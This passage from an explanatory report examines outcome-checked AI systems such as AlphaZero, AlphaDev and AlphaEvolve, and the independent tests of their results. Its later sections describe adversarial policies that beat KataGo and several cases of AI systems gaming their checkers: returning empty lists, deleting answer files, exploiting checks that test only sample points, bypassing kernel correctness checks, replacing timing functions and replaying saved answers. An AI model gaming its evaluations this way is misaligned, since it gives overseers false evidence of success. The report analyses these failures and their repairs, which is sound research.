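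The mathematicians also had to check whether high scores were real. One said it takes "a lot of effort to close the loopholes". A second AI assistant looked for common loopholes before each run, but other loopholes still appeared during the search. The study does not report how many hours this work took, or how the same mathematicians would have done without AlphaEvolve.

Pelleriti and colleagues found signs that even a well-defined score can be misleading. On programming-contest problems, they took the best-scoring programs from each run and retested them on a separate set of hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that they had improved on the visible tests without a matching improvement on the hidden ones. Whoever writes an evaluator therefore has to choose test cases that represent the intended task, as well as a sensible scoring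 formula.

### What the outcome signal could do alone

The outcome signal contributed the most on its own in Go. The rules determined who won each game, and self-play and search used those results to produce a program that beat a network trained to imitate experts. People designed the method but did not have to specify which kinds of move the program should explore.

Besides a reliable correctness test, AlphaDev needed either a trained network or a good human program to start from. AlphaEvolve also checked every attempt automatically, but its search relied on what the language model had learned from people and often on expert advice about where to look. AlphaEvolve can find constructions that experts have missed, but it is weaker evidence than AlphaZero that a system can succeed without expert knowledge.

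The Go comparison shows that checked outcomes have an advantage over imitation, but language models also learn from human ratings. None of these experiments replaced the checker with human ratings and kept everything else the same, so they do not measure how much better checked outcomes would be than ratings.

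## Independent re-examination of the results

DeepMind never released AlphaZero or AlphaDev, so outsiders can't rerun the published experiments. Instead, they have questioned the test conditions, rebuilt AlphaZero's method from its description and tried to beat the results. AlphaEvolve's constructions are easier to examine because anyone can check them directly.

### The Stockfish dispute

In the preprint's chess match, both programs had exactly one minute for each move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Chess.com in December 2017 that this weakened Stockfish, because its programmers had put a lot of work into how it decides when to spend extra time on a critical move. He added that the version used was a year old and ran on far more threads than anyone had properly tested, with too little memory to store its analysis. Other critics pointed out that it had no opening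 library or endgame tables. Romstad expected more draws under normal conditions, but did not claim that Stockfish would have won.

The 2018 paper dealt with most of these objections. Stockfish managed its own clock, had 32 gigabytes of memory instead of one, and could consult endgame tables. Extra matches addressed the complaints about its outdated version and missing opening library. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted, but AlphaZero still won clearly. However, DeepMind ran every match itself, and the programs ran on different kinds of chip, which there is no agreed way to equalize.

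Volunteers tested the method independently through Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that began in 2018. They rebuilt AlphaZero from the published description and generated the training games on their own computers. In May 2019 Leela beat Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which neither team organised. The method's strength in chess therefore did not depend on DeepMind's match conditions. Stockfish retook the lead after its developers added a small neural network to its evaluation in 2020, and they later trained that network partly on Leela's data.

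For Go, Facebook's open replication, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against top professionals. KataGo, an open program by David Wu, then surpassed ELF after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics chips, while ELF had needed about 2,000. Like ELF, KataGo starts from random play, but in addition to wins and losses, it learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. A computer can read both from the finished game. KataGo therefore confirms that self-play works without human games, and it shows that training on wins and losses alone is inefficient.

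### Shorter and faster sorting routines

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Neri (2023) gave two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. One has 14 instructions but contains a loop, so the processor executes 10 instructions if the third number is already the largest and 20 otherwise. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It uses a small table to convert the results of three comparisons into each number's sorted position, and it needs instructions outside the small set that AlphaDev's sorting programs use. The two programs show that the original claim was too broad, but neither disproves it for that set.

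Neri also timed an ordinary C++ routine that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. With the clang compiler, AlphaDev's routine took 7% longer on an AMD Ryzen 7 1800X processor and 18% longer on an Intel i7-10510U. With the gcc compiler, it took 25% and 29% longer. This supports Kutenin's view that saving one copy instruction has little effect on speed.

In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) searched for sorting routines without machine learning. Their method runs each partial program on every ordering of the input and counts how many different arrangements remain. A correct program ends with one, so a falling count indicates progress, and the search drops programs whose counts are too high relative to the others. It also merges programs that have had the same effect so far.

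On an ordinary computer, Ullrich and Hack's method found the sorting routine for three numbers in about 0.1 seconds, for four in 2.4 seconds and for five in 11 minutes. AlphaDev's reported times, on specialised chips, were 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17.5 hours. AlphaDev-S, the version that made random changes, had failed to find any of these routines from scratch. A hand-designed measure of progress was therefore enough to replace AlphaDev's trained network on these short sorts. Ullrich and Hack did not attempt the routines with branches, where AlphaDev had its clearest advantage.

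Ullrich and Hack also ran slower searches that are guaranteed to find any shorter program. For three numbers, the minimum is 11 instructions, or 17 counting the six that read and write memory, which confirms AlphaDev's result for this instruction set. For four numbers, a two-week search found no program of 19 instructions, so the minimum is 20, or 28 counting memory access. AlphaDev's routine for four numbers has the same length as the standard sorting network, the human benchmark, because no shorter program exists. For five numbers, Ullrich and Hack give only an estimate.

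They tested programs only on lists without repeated numbers and argued that this was enough, but with these instructions a program can pass that test and still fail when numbers repeat. For example, a program could start by comparing X with Y. If X is smaller, it copies X to a spare register T. If X is larger, it copies Y to T and then X to Y. Finally, it copies T to X. This sorts any two different numbers, but given 5 and 5 it never puts either number in T, so X ends up with whatever T held before. The proofs of minimum length are still sound, because a program that sorts every list must also sort lists without repeats. But some of the 5,602 shortest programs they found for three numbers might fail when numbers repeat.

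The table gives their timings, in milliseconds, for three-number routines on an AMD Ryzen 7 5800X.

| Routine | On its own | Inside quicksort | Inside mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest found by enumeration | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
| Neri's best | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| AlphaDev's | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Hand-written, using ordinary swaps | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |

Quicksort and mergesort are standard methods for sorting long lists. In both tests, Neri's best routine was the one with 15 instructions. The comparison somewhat favors the enumeration method, because Ullrich and Hack used the same test to choose the fastest of thousands of programs and to report their results.

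The choice of instructions mattered more than any of these differences. Some processor instructions directly return the smaller or larger of two numbers. A standard sorting network that used them took 12.2 milliseconds on the test for five numbers, compared with 16.2 for AlphaDev's routine. AlphaDev could not find this improvement because its designers had not given it those instructions.

### The 48-multiplication method without complex numbers

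Getting down to 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices was not new in itself. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd used the identity

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1 + y_2)(x_2 + y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

This replaces two products with three, but $x_1x_2$ depends only on a row of the first matrix and $y_1y_2$ only on a column of the second, so a program can calculate each once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices, the total is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 products, which Abraham Waksman reduced to 46 in 1970. But the identity requires $x_2y_2 = y_2x_2$, which holds for numbers but generally not for matrices. These methods therefore cannot work on the blocks of a larger matrix, as Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's can.

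The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) raised a different objection in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when both matrices are real. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method could need as many as 144 real multiplications for real matrices.

Mathematicians removed this problem the same month. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, used the fact that for any invertible matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$,

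$$(U^{-1}AV)(V^{-1}BW) = U^{-1}(AB)W$$

A program can therefore transform $A$ and $B$, multiply the results with AlphaEvolve's method, and undo the transformation to get $AB$. Since $U$, $V$ and $W$ are fixed, this adds only multiplications by constants, which don't count toward the 48. With one choice of $U$, $V$ and $W$, every coefficient in the new method is a rational number, and the method works in any number system that allows division by 2.

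Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) note in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* that someone had announced a similar 48-multiplication result earlier, but that it requires complex numbers. AlphaEvolve may therefore not have been the first to reach 48, but its method was the one that led to a version for real numbers.

The 2026 paper reduces the rounding errors that build up when a computer applies the method to large matrices. Under one standard measure, the bound on the error for $n \times n$ matrices grows as $n^{2.335}$, compared with $n^{2.628}$ for the 2025 version and $n^{2.772}$ for Strassen's method. Under another measure, Strassen's bound is still slightly better. The improvement requires about 20% more operations.

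Davis's doubts about practical value are still partly justified. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* lists a version that needs about $7.4n^{2.792}$ operations, including additions. Winograd's variant of Strassen's method needs about $6n^{2.807}$. If both methods split the matrices all the way down to single numbers, the new one needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows.

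Nobody has found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 47 multiplications, as AlphaTensor did in arithmetic modulo 2. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding such a method as an unsolved problem and describes 48 as unlikely to be the minimum.

### The kissing number after 593

The record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions stood at 582 for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in 2025. Davis calculated that, with a proven upper limit of 868, the extra sphere narrowed the range of possible answers by only 0.36%. He found Ganzhinov's work more interesting because it came from a general study of symmetry.

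The record was broken within a year. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents post solutions to open problems, see each other's best attempts and discuss them. A public checker scores every submission. The agents first found an arrangement of 594 spheres that overlapped slightly, then reduced the overlap almost to zero. One agent noticed that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were very close to integers. Rounding them gave an exact arrangement that the checker could confirm.

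The same technique soon reached 600 spheres. The arrangements had 496 spheres in common, and the agents built on this shared structure to reach 604 by April 11, 2026, according to Together AI. In September, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still gave 604 as the record in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*.

EinsteinArena also listed 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve had the previous best score, and EinsteinArena's agents improved nine of those scores within about two months. Some gains were tiny, such as from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721 in a problem about spreading points over a sphere. Others were substantial, such as from 1.341 to 1.281 (lower is better) in a problem about polynomials. For at least one of the nine, people already knew much better solutions than AlphaEvolve's.

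AlphaEvolve's records were therefore real improvements, but many were not close to the best possible. The newer results also strengthen the case for checking outcomes, because agents using a similar checker produced them.

### Unreported failures

Davis also thought AlphaEvolve's first paper made its success rate hard to judge. The team described the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set records but not the more than 37 on which it did not. He wanted to know, for example, whether the team had tried the kissing number problem in other dimensions. He also asked how much human time and computing each result had taken and how many attempts had failed. Davis acknowledged that he was not a mathematician. He was impressed by the range of problems and by how few samples AlphaEvolve needed.

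The study of 67 problems by Georgiev and colleagues partly addresses the concern about selective reporting, because it includes failures as well as successes. But it does not fully account for the labor and computing behind every result, and Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote it. It is much better evidence about which problems suit AlphaEvolve than about how much expert effort a typical success requires.

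### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If experts can learn ideas from a stronger system, they may still be able to supervise it. Schut and colleagues tested whether chess grandmasters could learn ideas extracted from AlphaZero's neural network. To check that each idea was teachable before involving the grandmasters, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the idea only if the weaker version's choice of moves improved.

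After studying AlphaZero's preferred continuations, all four grandmasters agreed with it more often in new positions that illustrated the same ideas. The lowest final score was 42%, so the player who had started at 0% gained at least 42 percentage points.

The study had no untaught group for comparison, so practice or easier positions could explain part of the gain. It also counted AlphaZero's own move as the right answer, so even if the lesson caused all of the gain, the players had learned to follow AlphaZero rather than to catch its mistakes. People supervising a stronger system would also need to recognise positions in which it is wrong.

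## Defeats of superhuman players and exploited checkers

Go has clear examples of positions that a superhuman program gets wrong and an amateur can see why. In 2022 researchers trained an attacker that beat the Go program KataGo in almost every game, although a novice could beat the attacker. The rules scored these games correctly, and KataGo lost because its training had left it unprepared for certain positions. In other systems the fault was in the checker, which gave high scores to bad work. These problems need different remedies. More varied training games may help a program with gaps in its experience, but a longer search against a faulty checker is more likely to find its faults.

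### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker with almost the same method as AlphaZero. Instead of playing itself, the attacker played every training game against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its weights directly.

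The attacker started from random play and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it played early, weak versions first and moved to a stronger one each time it was winning often enough. Once it could beat the latest network, the team gradually increased how much KataGo searched before each move.

The first attack exploited the way computers score Go. The attacker took one corner and scattered a few stones across the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules that KataGo trained with, the scattered stones denied KataGo points for the empty area around them, so the attacker won. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker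 lost all 1,000 test games.

They then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and this attacker found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

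Wang and colleagues tested this cyclic attack against KataGo at several levels of search, measured in simulations, or visits, per move.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | no search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

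The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The result at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, but extra search clearly helps KataGo without making it safe.

The attacker beat KataGo without being good at Go. According to *Human games*, Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat the attacker by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another. KataGo beats strong humans, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker. A single rating, such as the Elo numbers for AlphaGo Zero, cannot represent these circular results.

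### An amateur's wins and attacks on other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who worked on the project, learned the cyclic attack by studying the attacker's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without further computer help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it a head start of nine stones. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

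The same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker had never trained against either program, and its search incorrectly modeled them as replying like KataGo. People have since used the attack to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

The closest evidence about AlphaZero itself comes from Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a private replica. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacking program won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. With 800 visits, the replica was at least as strong as a top-200 professional. The weakness therefore probably comes from something these programs share.

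### Why correct results did not prevent the losses

Training reduces a program's average error over the positions that occur in its own games. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of those positions contain a ring like the ones in the attack. With AlphaZero's loss, the average error of the value estimate is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,E_{\text{ordinary}} + \varepsilon\,E_{\text{ring}}$$

where each $E$ is the average of $(z-v)^2$ over positions of that type. The result $z$ and the estimate $v$ both lie between −1 and 1, so $E_{\text{ring}}$ can never exceed 4. If one position in a million contained such a ring, a network that was completely wrong about all of them would add at most 0.000004 to its average error. Training would do almost nothing to correct it.

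Self-play can also keep such positions rare. If the value estimate rates a ring as safe, the search is unlikely to choose an attack on it. The opponent uses the same network and makes the same error, so neither side attacks, and no losses occur that would correct the estimate. In the Financial Times' *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* (2023), Adam Gleave, who co-led the study, suggested that KataGo had trained on too few similar games because people rarely use the tactic.

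Like KataGo, the attacker learned mainly from wins and losses, so that signal was good enough to find the weakness. The attacker was rewarded for beating KataGo rather than a copy of itself, which led it to positions that rarely came up in KataGo's self-play. Mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo reached superhuman strength in a real training run while remaining highly exploitable.

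### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions that contained the cyclic attack. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

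In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other addressed KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small areas. Wu had suggested that this might make KataGo misjudge large groups. The researchers trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant points directly.

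| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

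In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and plans to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

In the nine-round defence, KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games, but later attackers found rings of a slightly different size or shape. People barely notice these differences and find all the variants about equally easy to defend against. The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are not the cause. That leaves self-play as a likely explanation, or some general weakness of neural networks.

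These results suggest that rarity is only part of the problem. The defended versions of KataGo had trained on many rings, all with correct results, and still had not learned the general idea that an amateur picks up quickly. But the defences made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against many different attackers might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They also suggest training a varied population of players, but did not test this.

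### Early cases of checker exploitation

A faulty checker causes a different kind of failure, which researchers knew about long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) collects examples. In one, a system called GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program by editing its code. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave perfect scores to programs that didn't work.

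*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with 26 more stories about surprising AI behavior, distinguishes two causes. Either the score rewards the wrong thing, or a bug in the surrounding software lets the system avoid the task. The empty list came from a bad score, and checking that the output contains the same items as the input would fix it. The deleted files came from a bug in the surrounding software, and preventing programs from accessing the answers would fix it. The paper notes that the boundary between the two causes is often unclear.

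### A condition tested only at sample points

Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. Some of their problems require a function that is never negative. A computer cannot test every point, so a simple checker tests only a sample of them, and AlphaEvolve could exploit the gaps between those points.

For example, suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the smallest possible area under it. The best possible area is zero. The checker tests the function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and a search program proposes

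$$f(x) = 0.01 - \sin^2(10\pi x)$$

At every tested point the sine is zero, so $f$ is 0.01 and passes. Halfway between tested points, such as at 0.05, the sine is 1 or −1 and $f$ is −0.99. The total area is −0.49, which no valid function can match. Multiplying $f$ by 1,000 gives an area of −490, and the scaled function still passes.

Testing twice as many points would catch this function, but $0.01 - \sin^2(20\pi x)$ would pass the new test with the same area. A better repair uses a limit on how steep the function can be. If its slope never exceeds $L$ in either direction and the tested points are a distance $h$ apart, every $x$ is within $h/2$ of some tested point $x_k$, so

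$$f(x) \ge f(x_k) - \frac{Lh}{2}$$

The checker can therefore guarantee that $f$ is never negative by requiring a value of at least $Lh/2$ at every tested point. For the first function above, $L$ is about 31.4 and $h$ is 0.1, so the required value is 1.57 and the function fails. But the checker also rejects some valid functions, such as those that equal zero at a tested point.

AlphaEvolve found a related loophole on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, which concerned the overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself. The checker estimated areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with highly irregular functions that made the estimates wrong and received impossibly high scores.

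The researchers say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant over intervals of a fixed width. A computer can find the area under a step function by addition and confirm that the function is never negative by checking each step once. They used this set-up on several closely related problems and improved the best known bounds. The loophole was easy to notice because the scores were impossible, but a false score just above the previous record would be harder to notice because it would look like a discovery.

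### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics chips. Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 401* that Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks.

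Outside users tested the kernels and could not reproduce the results. One of them found that some kernels avoided the correctness check by exploiting how the evaluation code handled memory. Sakana acknowledged this in a correction, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, and said the system could also find other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, strengthened the evaluation code and promised a revised paper.

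*EvoEngineer* (2025) measured the flaw's effect by retesting the kernels that Sakana had released, then running the method again with the flaw fixed. In the table, a speed of 1 means as fast as PyTorch.

| Measure | Original results | Released kernels, retested | New run, flaw fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speed, all tasks | 1.13 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Tasks faster than PyTorch | 63 | 22 | 49 |
| Median speed on those tasks | 1.52 | 1.66 | 2.94 |

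The typical released kernel was therefore slower than the software it was supposed to improve. The search method did work, since the new run beat PyTorch on 49 tasks, but its typical gains were far below 10 to 100 times. The faulty checker had inflated the scores and had also led the search to worse kernels than the repaired checker did.

Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows that the problem went beyond one company's code. Kernels could pass the checks of KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), some kernels gave fixed outputs for particular inputs or relied on assumptions about the network's weights. In the follow-up, excluding the affected tasks reduced the overall speedup from 3.13 to 1.49 times, removing about three-quarters of the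 apparent gain.

AI agents still submit exploits to stricter benchmarks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of its AI agent's submissions. The most common trick, in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required and convert the result back. Another 3.3% replaced the function that measured the running time, and 1.6% saved the correct answers during the correctness check and replayed them during the timing. These figures include only detected exploits.

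### Repairs and the evidence for them

Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast checker that used rounded numbers and a slower one that used exact fractions. They describe the fast one as leaky. For a related problem about packing spheres, they needed fractions and extra-precise numbers to define a checker at all. They don't report how many false results each version accepted, so the evidence comes from their experience rather than a measured comparison. In the kissing number problem, they accepted arrangements in which the spheres overlapped by a total of less than about $10^{-20}$, then relied on a mathematical argument that such a small error could be removed.

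Hidden tests catch programs that fit only the cases used during the search. In Pelleriti and colleagues' results for one programming contest, the best programs from two systems both improved on the visible tests, but on the hidden tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610. A hidden test works only while the search cannot adapt to it. In the example with the sine function, a finer grid therefore works well only as a test after the search has finished.

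Independent recomputation checks a finished result with a different method. For a problem that asks how to overlap triangles so they cover the least area, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the area with a geometry library and then checked it by sampling many points. For another problem, they retested AlphaEvolve's polynomials on a denser set of points after the search. They report no errors from either check, which supports those results but doesn't show how well the checks catch cheating. The *EvoEngineer* retest is stronger evidence that rechecking works, because it found that about two-thirds of the apparent successes were not real.

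Proof checkers can cover every case instead of a sample. When AlphaEvolve constructed sets of numbers with few different sums and products, its results seemed to beat a known growth rate for prime numbers around one billion. The mathematicians concluded that the advantage came from testing fairly small sets and would disappear for larger ones. A proof checker would not have accepted the general claim from those tests. But the study's only example of such a check is the Kakeya result that AlphaProof translated into Lean, which was possible only because Lean's library already contained every step the proof needed.

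Designers can also attack their own checkers first. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), researchers instruct an AI agent to get the highest possible speed score by any means, to find loopholes and close them. This resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go and probably has the same limitation, which is that a new attacker may find exploits that the first one missed.

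## Theoretical arguments for and against the extension to other tasks

A computer can test the results of board games, sorting routines and sphere packings. Researchers disagree about how many other tasks can be tested this way, and about what happens when developers train a powerful system on a test that is slightly wrong.

### Why a checker can take a system past its supervisor

Many solutions are easier to check than to find. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He gives the example of a sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but only moments to check. By contrast, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and some claims are far harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good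 for people. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a competition problem takes seconds to grade, and thorough tests make many programming tasks similarly quick to check.

A checker also lets search and learning improve each other. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, and the checker picks out the correct one. Developers can then train the model on the answers that passed. In an idealised form, the new policy is

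$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,c(x,y')}$$

where $c(x,y)$ is 1 if the checker accepts answer $y$ to problem $x$, and 0 if it rejects it.

Training a model on its own correct answer to a single problem only teaches it to repeat that answer. The method is more useful if the model also gets better at similar problems. If its success rate on them rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the next 1,000 attempts will produce about ten correct answers, and the model will be able to solve some harder problems. No supervisor has to know how to solve any of them. AlphaZero used a more elaborate version of this training loop, with tree search instead of repeated guessing.

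### From grading attempts to writing the checker

People still have to use judgment, but they do so when writing the checker instead of when grading each attempt. Alperen Keles, a blogger whose work Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same program. The checks therefore still depend on someone's view of what matters.

Writing a checker makes the supervisor's job easier in one way. For FunSearch, the researchers had to define a cap set, but they did not need to know what a good one looks like. The job is also harder in another way, because a person grading an attempt can notice an unexpected trick and mark it down, whereas someone writing a checker has to anticipate the trick.

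*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) argues that when a program passes its tests or a proof passes a proof checker, researchers may claim that it meets the stated constraints, but not automatically that it establishes a broader scientific finding.

### Conditions for outcome checking

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of just passed or failed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives a shorter list in *Verifiability* (2025): a system must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each.

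Both lists barely cover two requirements that mattered in the DeepMind systems and their successors. The system needs some early success to learn from, and it must be unable to tamper with the checker, for example by editing the tests or the clock.

| Condition | AlphaZero | AlphaDev | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker captures the goal | Yes, the rules define a win | Fully for fixed-length sorts, partly for VarInt and hashing | Fully for some constructions, partly where it tests samples or uses a simulator |
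| Trials are cheap | 44 million chess games in nine hours | Millions of programs, but timing each one was too slow | Thousands of programs, each of which can take 100 hours of computing |
| There is early success to learn from | Yes, even weak players win games against each other | Yes, through rewards for partly correct programs | Yes, from a working starting program and a trained language model |
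| The system cannot act on the checker | Yes, it can only make legal moves | Probably, since it had few permitted instructions | Only if users isolate the evaluation code from the programs it runs |

AlphaZero meets these conditions almost perfectly, so it is a poor guide to tasks that don't meet them. AlphaEvolve is closer to ordinary work and also needs the most help. It writes general-purpose code, which can affect a computer in many more ways than a chess move can.

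Early success matters because a system that never succeeds gets the same reward for everything and learns nothing. In the formula for the new policy, $c$ is then 0 for every answer the model produces, so the fraction is undefined. For example, a computer can check a guess at a long random password instantly and without error, but a guess with only one wrong character gets no more reward than a random guess.

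Wei supports verifier's law by pointing out that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that most are easy to verify. This is weak evidence because, as Wei says, tests that are hard to verify seldom become popular. Testing the law would require comparing verifiable and unverifiable tasks of similar difficulty, and that comparison is missing. Wei also predicts that AI will soon solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. This prediction is hard to disprove, because a problem that stays unsolved may be unsolvable. The law is more useful as advice about where to expect fast progress. Karpathy expects tasks without these properties to lag, because progress on them has to come from imitation or skills learned on other tasks.

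### How many accepted candidates are real

A checker can be very accurate and still accept mostly bad work, if good work is rare. Suppose that a share $p$ of candidates are real improvements, that the checker accepts all of them, and that it wrongly passes a share $f$ of the rest. The share of accepted candidates that are real is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

The table shows what happens to a billion candidates if one in a million is a real improvement.

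| The checker wrongly passes | Real improvements accepted | False acceptances | Share of accepted candidates that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| one in a million | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 50% |
| one in a billion | 1,000 | about 1 | about 99.9% |

A checker that is wrong once in 10,000 times would work very well for grading exams, where many of the answers are right. But if only about one candidate in a million is correct, about 99% of the candidates the checker accepts are wrong, and training on them would mostly teach the model to produce more wrong answers.

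Adding a second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If each check wrongly passes one candidate in 10,000, both will wrongly pass only one in 100 million, and about 99% of the accepted candidates will be real. The second check adds nothing if it wrongly passes the same candidates as the first.

### Why stronger search needs a better checker

As a search succeeds, each new record is harder to beat, so real improvements become rarer and false ones make up a larger share of what an imperfect checker passes. If only one candidate in a billion is a real improvement, a checker that wrongly passes one in a billion will produce as many false records as real ones.

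A longer search is also more likely to find a wrong answer that the checker accepts. If the checker wrongly passes one candidate in 10,000, a search of 1,000 candidates has about a 10% chance of finding at least one such error, and a search of 100,000 is almost certain to find one.

These figures assume that errors turn up at random, but a search like AlphaEvolve's builds on whatever scores best. A false score can also be far better than any real one, as with the function that dipped below zero between the tested points. Suppose a checker accepts 1,000 real improvements and one false one, and the false one scores highest. Then 99.9% of the accepted results are real, but a program that reports only its best result will report the false one.

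Wei's condition that the score should closely track quality therefore isn't enough, because a score can agree with quality on almost every candidate and still fail on the few that a strong search will find. Repeating the measurement averages out random noise, such as variation in running times, but it doesn't correct for a loophole, which gives the same false score every time.

### A Go program trained on human ratings

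A model of human ratings is also a kind of checker, but Karpathy (2024) argues in *RLHF is just barely RL* that it would have been hopeless for Go. He imagines training AlphaGo with RLHF, as developers train chatbots. People would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, a reward model would be trained on those comparisons, and AlphaGo would learn to play moves leading to positions that the model rated highly.

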